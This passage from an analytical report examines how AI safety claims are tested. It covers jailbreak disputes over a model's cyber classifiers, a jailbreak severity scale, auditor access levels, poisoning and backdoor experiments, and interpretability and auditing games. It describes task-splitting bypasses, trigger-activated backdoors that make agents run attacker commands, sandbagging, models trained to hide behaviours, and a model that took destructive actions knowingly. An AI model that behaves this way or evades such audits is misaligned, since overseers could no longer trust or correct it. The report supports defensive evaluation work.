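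| No disclosed jailbreak was "concerning" and led to a "harmful result" | Too loose to refute | Anthropic decides what is concerning or harmful |

Another reason the claim about universal jailbreaks is hard to refute is that it covers only what testers had found by a certain date. It would remain true even if someone found a universal jailbreak later. The UK institute's partial success was a more direct warning about the claim than anything in Amazon's paper. Franco's measurements included hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5, but they do not refute the claim because no single technique worked on most requests.

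The figure of thousands of hours of testing also remains true, but the episode makes it less reassuring. Either the testers never tried asking for repairs, and so missed a very simple wording, or they did and thought the answers acceptable, which means their standard for a failure was more lenient than the government's. A buyer cannot tell from the number of hours which of these happened.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A developer that decides case by case what counts as a jailbreak can keep claiming for a long time that none has been found. It can prevent the suspicion that it is doing this by publishing its criteria before testing starts.

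### The repair as a new claim

Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's paper in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. This is a new safety attestation and needs the same details as any other. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tried, whether they used different code and wording, or whether the attacker could revise a blocked request. Supporting "over 99%" at 95% confidence would take at least 299 independent cases with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

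A block rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every request to repair code would score 100%. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Such false alarms are hard to avoid, because a classifier whose only input is the conversation has to treat an attacker and a defender alike when they paste in the same code and make the same request. If it blocks 99% of these requests from attackers, it also blocks 99% of the identical requests from defenders.

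Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the reported technique, but the extra false alarms made the model less useful to defenders. Knowing who is asking would help, which is why Anthropic offers looser safeguards to vetted users. Identity checks are therefore part of the defence, and a test of the classifier alone doesn't cover them.

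The figure also doesn't cover variants of the attack, such as wording the request differently or splitting the work into pieces that each look innocent. Nasr and colleagues re-tested defences trained on known attacks and found that adaptive attacks nearly always beat them, so a patch for one published technique deserves some suspicion until someone has tried to get round it.

Later tests of Fable 5.1 suggest that splitting the work is still possible to some extent. According to Anthropic, in ten of the 11 candidate breaks that Trajectory Labs reported, the testers divided a task into defensive or educational requests and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. When they did state the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Each attack took a lot of manual effort. The few working exploits all needed a second model's help, so the safeguards limited what the testers could get from Fable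 5.1.

By September, Anthropic had changed its policy to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. In the remaining Trajectory Labs candidate, a session in which the model had found and patched a vulnerability, Anthropic ruled that the policy allowed this. Finding flaws by asking for repairs was a bypass in June, the target of a new classifier in July and ordinary use in September. An outsider counting jailbreaks over those months would have recorded an improvement because the policy changed.

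### The government testers' verdict

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault attributes both this verdict and the 99% figure to Anthropic, so the press coverage does not confirm them independently.

The verdict probably reflects what CAISI told the company. The department that had just imposed the controls could easily have contradicted a false account, and it had little reason to flatter Anthropic's safeguards. But Anthropic is an interested party, and its summary omits the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the success rates. A company can also take a favourable phrase from a report that contains serious criticism.

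The verdict also covers both the old and new safeguards, so CAISI's researchers apparently considered even the version that Amazon had bypassed extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. It provides no evidence that the new classifier made the model safer, since the old version received the same praise. Readers would need CAISI's results for each version against the same attacks to judge whether it did.

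### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks on four criteria and said it was drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published a fuller draft within days, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The four criteria work as follows:

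- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or attack types on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
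- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Graders add the scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is 0, in which case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. They can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposes a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, is unlikely to be fixed soon, or becomes more dangerous when combined with another finding.

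*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and getting the model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0. Anthropic also considers a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it is CJS-0 now that every scanner detects it.

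Amazon's finding gets very different scores on this scale depending on whose account is right.

| Criterion | If Anthropic is right | If the government is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models matched the results | High, because the technique opens up Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | Fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: a three-word request, then manual steps |
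| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while confidential; full marks after the press printed the wording |
| Provisional level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and higher after publication |

The whole disagreement is about the first row, so the missing experiment is one with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Under the rule about repairs, if Moussouris was right that the behaviour could not be fixed, a grader could cite that as a reason to raise the level, even though she considered the behaviour harmless.

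### "Critical severity" in the Fable 5.1 card

Anthropic was referring to this scale when it said in the September card that it had found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It added that the same remained true for Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large gain in capability.

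The September claim is weaker than the one Anthropic made in June. It might not rule out a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find and that its discoverer kept secret, as the June claim would have, because such a jailbreak could fall below the critical level. According to the card, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but that result comes from one firm's campaign.

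Confidentiality makes the September claim even easier to satisfy. Hired testers usually report to the developer in private, so their findings score zero for discoverability at first. A developer could receive a very dangerous technique from its own red team and truthfully report no critical jailbreak, unless it used its discretion to raise the level. The UK institute had come closer than any other tester to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In the next round, Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

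### Objections to a scale drafted by developers

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in how it turns out. Anthropic first proposed it while defending itself over Amazon's finding, and the rule that scoring stops at zero capability gain turns Anthropic's main defence into a general principle. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is a co-drafter, an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models. Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers can already do is still sensible, because blocking information that every other model provides protects few people. But governments and independent researchers would have more reason to trust the scale if they helped set the cut-offs and someone other than the developer did the scoring.

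The moving baseline is a problem even if everyone scores honestly. Each developer can use its competitors' models as a baseline, so when one developer releases a model that finds harder flaws, the same output from the others' models gets a lower severity score. Scores could fall across the industry while attackers' abilities grow. Recording the absolute capability that each jailbreak unlocks, alongside its score, would reveal this.

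Adding up the four criteria also combines how much damage an attack can do with how likely people are to use it, which security teams often assess separately. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with systems that rank ordinary software flaws. Among these, CVSS rates severity and EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. A single CJS level cannot distinguish a moderately harmful public attack from an extremely harmful secret one, although the first calls for a quick patch and the second for close monitoring and perhaps a redesign.

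The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes fraud without a cyber element from the scope of its cyber classifiers, and the scale has no criterion for an injected instruction that makes an agent leak its user's data. The insurer worried about hostile emails would therefore learn nothing about that risk from the absence of a critical jailbreak.

Developers could answer several of these objections by publishing the score on each criterion, the comparison models and the difficulty of the targets. Readers who disagreed about the baseline could then work out the level themselves.

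## Attacks that cannot be assessed without access to the model's internals

External testers assessed Fable 5's safeguards by sending the model requests and reading its answers. This method can find jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is a request, but it does not show whether someone tampered with the training data, whether a thief could copy the weights, or what the model would do after an attacker had trained it to stop refusing requests.

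### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than a model's outputs, and set out which tests become possible with deeper access.

An assessor who can see only a system's outputs (black-box access) can run fixed test sets, write attacks by hand, let an automated attacker refine its prompts, and try attacks that worked on other models. When an attack fails, the assessor often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack, because they can't study the parts of the system separately from outputs alone.

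Grey-box access gives an assessor some internal information, such as logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole reply, so an assessor can calculate that a model would give a particular harmful reply once in a million times without sampling a million replies. The total chance of harm is higher, because there are many ways to word the same harmful content. A developer can also give assessors access to unprotected variants, such as the model without its classifiers or a helpful-only version. Attacking each variant separately shows how much each safeguard contributes.

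White-box access gives an assessor the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. It also provides gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. The assessor can use gradients to search for attacks that look like nonsense and that a person would be very unlikely to write. The assessor can also change the activations directly, fine-tune the model to look for abilities that safety training has hidden, and use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders and probes.

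Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results "outside-the-box" access. An assessor with this access can look for poisoned documents and trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Access to the weights can't replace outside-the-box access, because the weights don't include a readable list of the training data.

### How the argument has fared

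Casper and colleagues concluded that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had, and that deeper access allows much more scrutiny. Later evidence strongly supports the second conclusion for backdoors, but supports it less clearly for jailbreaks and prompt injection. They noted that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, but accepted that some black-box methods were competitive against language models. Since then, people and AI agents have broken many defences by trying prompts and learning from the replies, as in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, so an assessor can mount strong attacks without access to the weights.

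Outside assessors' access to models has changed slowly. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary external audit of a leading private model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers who gave more access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public.

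The attack classes differ in how much an assessor can learn from outputs.

| Attack class | What outputs can show | What a fuller assessment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | That a particular attack works | Unprotected variants, to test each safeguard; weights, for stronger attacks |
| Prompt injection | That planted text changes what an agent does | The agent's permissions and action logs, in the product's own configuration |
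| Poisoning and backdoors | Very little, unless the tester has the trigger | Training data and records, and the weights |
| Extraction | Text that looks memorised or leaked | The original data or hidden instructions, for comparison |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Very little | Permission to fine-tune the model, and tests of the result |
| Theft of weights | Nothing | Evidence about the developer's security |

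### Experiments with poisoned training data

In the best-known poisoning experiment, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). If the attacker needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because even a small percentage of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

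The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

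The measure of success was how much the output's perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) rose when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 indicates a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

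Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not by itself prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

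Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text of a kind that occurs naturally on the intended victim's computer. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the training.

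| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

General ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after their initial training, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

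These high success rates required far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues used short documents, so a 0.1% share was about 500,000 of them. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was more complex and had to survive clean training. The rise with model size is more worrying, but nobody has shown that it continues up to the size of commercial models.

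### Why ordinary testing misses a secret trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is ten random lower-case letters. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, so a tester who tried a million of them would have roughly a one in 141 million chance of finding the right one. A backdoored model and a clean model would both pass, so passing would provide almost no evidence either way.

Adaptive red teaming also has difficulty finding precise backdoors. Someone looking for a jailbreak can learn from a partial answer or a hesitant refusal, but a precise backdoor gives no such hints. In the language-switching test, Souly and colleagues found that triggers that looked similar to the real one did not set off the backdoor.

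The trigger can be an ordinary detail, such as the year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to behave well until the system prompt gave a particular year. Testers who ran such a model before that year, with the real date in the prompt, would find nothing wrong.

Access to a model's weights makes it easier to search for a backdoor but doesn't guarantee finding one. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. They used the weights and knowledge of the attacker's aim, but not the training data. Two gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger, because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks that had the same effect. A method that also used the curvature of the model's responses succeeded 42% of the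 time. These backdoors were crude, and many of the models had become noticeably easier to jailbreak in general, so a careful attacker's backdoor would probably be harder to find.

Some methods only narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of one such method on a Llama 2 model with a trigger about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An assessor who had only the model's answers to those phrases would have had no reason to investigate them further.

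*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for some optimism. Its proof concerns attackers who can influence a model only through the answers attached to its training examples. If such training teaches the model to recognise triggers, it is also a method for learning the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same method to reconstruct that rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

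In experiments on four language models, when the secret rule was easy to learn and there were 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule was very hard to learn, neither side's models did better than chance.

The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which is the main obstacle in practice. This is a strong argument for giving auditors the training data, which may still contain them. Even then, an insider could have deleted the examples. Hu and colleagues also found that the more effective of their two kinds of poisoned document read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have little to detect. They suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, since the attack has to end in a harmful command whatever the trigger was. Limits on what the insurer's email assistant may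 do would therefore help against backdoors as well as injected instructions.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

The attacker in these experiments can only plant data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a more powerful attacker, a dishonest company that trains the model itself. In their example, a bank hires the company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details.

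They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm *D* can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one:

|Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]| is vanishingly small

"Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. A black-box observer can only query the model, while a white-box observer also has the weights, the architecture and the training data.

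| Observer | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature classifiers, with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| White-box | Random ReLU networks, with one hidden layer | Detecting a planted clique in a random graph is hard |

In the black-box proof, the altered model checks each input for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, an observer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which modern cryptography also requires. But the signature check remains in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues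 (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that white-box inspection would easily find it.

In the white-box proofs, the dishonest company runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern that no efficient test can detect. A client who supplied trustworthy random numbers and verified the training could block this attack.

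The white-box theorems do not cover today's language models, which have many layers and are trained for a long time by gradient descent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs need weights from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. The theorems do not show that any actual model has a backdoor. They also do not show that an outsider who poisons data can hide a backdoor from someone with the weights, which Goldwasser and colleagues thought unlikely.

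Later work has extended the results, with conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any neural network if the developer scrambles it with a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical, and extends the idea to language models under a further assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a result for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Eggen and colleagues hid backdoors in modern image classifiers and conjecture, but do not prove, that detecting them is infeasible.

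The result closest to current language models comes from Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024). In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, they built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A defender cannot trigger these backdoors even with the weights. The result is weaker in one respect, as they acknowledge, because white-box inspection may still detect that something is there.

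*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, depending on the task the model performs. For a language model, queries alone cannot rule out a backdoor planted by whoever controlled the weights. Whether inspecting the weights could always find one remains an open question.

### Stolen weights and harmful fine-tuning

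Assessing the risk of weight theft requires knowing who can read the files, how many copies exist, whether anyone would notice a large transfer, and what happened when hired testers tried to break in. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a thief can take a model that was never released. A system card that covers only the product would miss this risk even if all its results were correct.

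Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring and can fine-tune it, after which its built-in refusals offer little protection. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites earlier research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safety training, and even harmless examples weakened it. The harm from a theft therefore depends mainly on what the unprotected model can do. Anthropic's tests of its helpful-only models are better evidence of this than failed jailbreaks.

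Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. A developer that sells such a service should report whether its screening catches harmful training data and how the model behaves after fine-tuning on data that passes. If the developer sells no such service and keeps the weights private, its security practices are the main evidence about harmful fine-tuning as well.

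### Arguments for and against sharing the weights

The main argument for white-box testing is that it gives the assessor more power than most attackers have. If a skilled assessor with gradients and the right to fine-tune cannot make a model misbehave, someone typing into the product will probably struggle too. The testing also helps developers prepare for attackers who improve later or obtain the weights.

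Counting every successful white-box attack as a product vulnerability would exaggerate the risk, because customers cannot change a model's activations and a classifier in the product may stop a string that defeats the bare model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in use and partly because it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But those results cover only the inputs the auditor tried, so they provide little assurance that a model has no backdoors.

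Assessors can address much of this by repeating each white-box finding through the product and reporting both results. If the attack fails in the product, the weakness is still worth fixing, since the classifier may be the only thing blocking the attack. For a model with openly released weights, the distinction hardly matters because attackers have the same access as the assessor.

The other objection is that each additional person with the weights could leak them, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Casper and colleagues reply that safeguards could reduce this risk to roughly the level developers already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Their reply is reasonable for trade secrets but less reassuring about the theft of a highly capable model, where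 one careless auditor could do lasting damage.

### Testing without handing over a copy

Assessors can use a model's internals without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the assessor sends programs through an interface and the developer's servers run them on the real model. These programs could compute gradients, examine activations or fine-tune the model. In a variant, the developer supplies a mock model and mock data so that assessors can write and debug their tests before submitting them.

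The interface is difficult to design because some outputs could help someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues give the products of weights and activations as an example. They also propose a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests, because a developer that blocks too many of them weakens the audit.

Assessors can also work at the developer's premises, on machines that don't let them copy the model. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditing offers legal precedents, including confidentiality contracts, common professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest.

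Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise them. Their proposed assurance levels depend partly on the depth of access, and they consider the two highest not yet feasible.

These arrangements work better for some attack classes than for others. Remote access works well for fine-tuning tests and white-box jailbreaks because the assessor needs only the results. To search for poisoned data, the assessor needs the training records themselves, because a summary might omit the few documents that matter.

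## What interpretability evidence adds

An assessor who can read a model's activations may learn things that aren't apparent from its answers, such as whether the model represented a request as harmful before complying with it. Developers now report some such results in their system cards. Interpretability could provide the other evidence that Kaur wants for very rare harms. However, a finding about a model's internals supports a claim about jailbreaks or prompt injection only if researchers have connected it to those attacks.

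### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes an activation for every token. An activation is a list of numbers that later layers build on. Let *x* be one such activation and *d* the number of entries, often several thousand. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, the activation tends to shift in one direction when the text is French and in another when it is computer code.

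A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading such a direction. The researcher collects activations from requests labelled harmful or harmless, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *a* so that

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *a*)))

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. The product *w*·*x* multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it finds only what the researcher thought to look for.

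A successful probe shows that the activation contains some information, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether it does. The researcher averages the activations for one set of prompts, subtracts the average for a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of the difference *v* while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the push. If refusals become more common as α rises, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction probably influences refusals. The researcher also has to check that ordinary answers stay coherent, since a large enough push in any direction will disrupt the model.

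### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for useful directions without labels. Its encoder turns the activation *x* into *m* feature values, where *m* is usually much larger than *d*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* is the encoder's table of weights, with one row per feature, and *b* holds one bias per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *f* is a list of feature values that are either zero or positive. *D* is the decoder's table of weights, and each of its columns is the direction that belongs to one feature. The list *c* is a fixed baseline, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible on average:

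*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually keep the decoder's columns at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

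A small example uses *x* = (3, 4.5, 0.3), four features, λ = 0.1 and a baseline of zero, and each encoder row equals the matching decoder column.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · *x* | Bias | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.4 | −1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder adds 0.5 of the second direction to 4.4 of the third and gets (2.64, 4.02, 0). The squared differences come to 0.45 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49, so the loss is 0.94.

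The reconstruction misses only about 1.5% of the activation's squared length, but it leaves out the third entry entirely. If that entry distinguishes a planted instruction from ordinary text, a linear probe on *x* can detect it, but no analysis of these four features can.

People name an SAE's features by reading the texts that activate each one most. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of methods that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "rootkit/backdoor". Each name is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. A feature called "rootkit/backdoor" may respond to any discussion of malicious software, including a security lecture, and its presence would not mean that the model has a backdoor.

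### From a feature to a claim about an attack

Suppose the developer of the insurer's email assistant presents an SAE feature for "planted instruction" as evidence that the assistant resists prompt injection.

To provide evidence of resistance, the feature's activity would first have to differ between cases where the assistant obeys planted text and cases where it ignores it. The feature should also respond to hidden commands and not to innocent requests such as a change of address, but that alone is not enough, because a model can register an attack and still go along with it. In the June card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressive.

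If the feature helps the assistant resist injections, suppressing it should make them succeed more often and strengthening it should make them succeed less often. Intuition about what a direction does can be badly wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator a steering vector computed from honest and dishonest replies, to help it uncover behaviours that models had learned to hide. The investigator succeeded in 22.3% of runs with the vector and 35.5% without it.

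The feature then has to predict success on attacks that weren't used to choose it. Kaur calls the general requirement structural generalization, meaning that a good result reflects a property of the model and not of the particular test items. Randomly splitting one attack collection is a poor check because near-copies of the same attack end up on both sides. Holding out a whole family of attacks is better, for instance by choosing the feature on attacks that use fixed disguises and testing it on attacks found by tree search.

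SAEs have a mixed record on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes that read SAE features with linear probes that read the raw activations, and the raw-activation probes were better at detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar kinds of input. An SAE computes its feature values only from the activations, so it can make information easier to find but cannot add any, and it may lose some.

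The last condition is that the reconstruction loses little of importance. Researchers can test this by running the model on *x̂* in place of *x* and repeating the attacks. If the original assistant follows 5% of planted instructions and the version using reconstructions follows 20%, the SAE has dropped something that matters for resistance. Average reconstruction error over ordinary text could easily miss this, because attacks make up a tiny share of that text.

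The developer could use a feature that met all four conditions to predict which new attacks are likely to work, which a clean benchmark cannot show. The insurer would still need a measured success rate for the finished product, because the feature explains part of a mechanism but does not measure how often attackers succeed.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure how well interpretability tools work through auditing games, in which a red team trains a model with something hidden in it and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. Like positive controls in red teaming, these games test whether a method can detect something known to be there.

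The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the researchers could not estimate detection rates, because the game involved only ten models and one blue team, and a team that has seen the answers cannot repeat a blind test.

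SAEs, probes for sandbagging and a technique called fuzzing looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They discount those results because a method can succeed by chance. A method that guesses at random has a 5.5% chance of classifying at least eight of ten models correctly, and if researchers try ten such methods independently, the chance that at least one does this well is about 43%. People who know the answers can also unintentionally adjust a method until it produces them.

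AuditBench has many more models, so it can produce success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either chats that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, each with one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

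The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 runs per model with each tool.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
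| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes activations towards honest replies | 22.3% |

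The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although an ordinary chat product may not offer the kinds of sampling they use. User persona sampling and text completion both appeared in 2025 work by Marks and colleagues. In AuditBench, they did better than plain chat only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The best white-box tools were a steering vector derived from confessions and an "activation oracle", a model that describes activations in words. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

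How much white-box tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on chats, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, tools that had worked on the easier models often made the investigator do worse. An interpretability method that finds a planted behaviour may therefore miss the same behaviour if it was planted another way.

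These figures measure how well one agent performed with a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surfaced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator agent, because the agent used them too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a good guess. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that automated auditors still have severe limitations and that people remain better at detection, so skilled people might have got more from the SAE.

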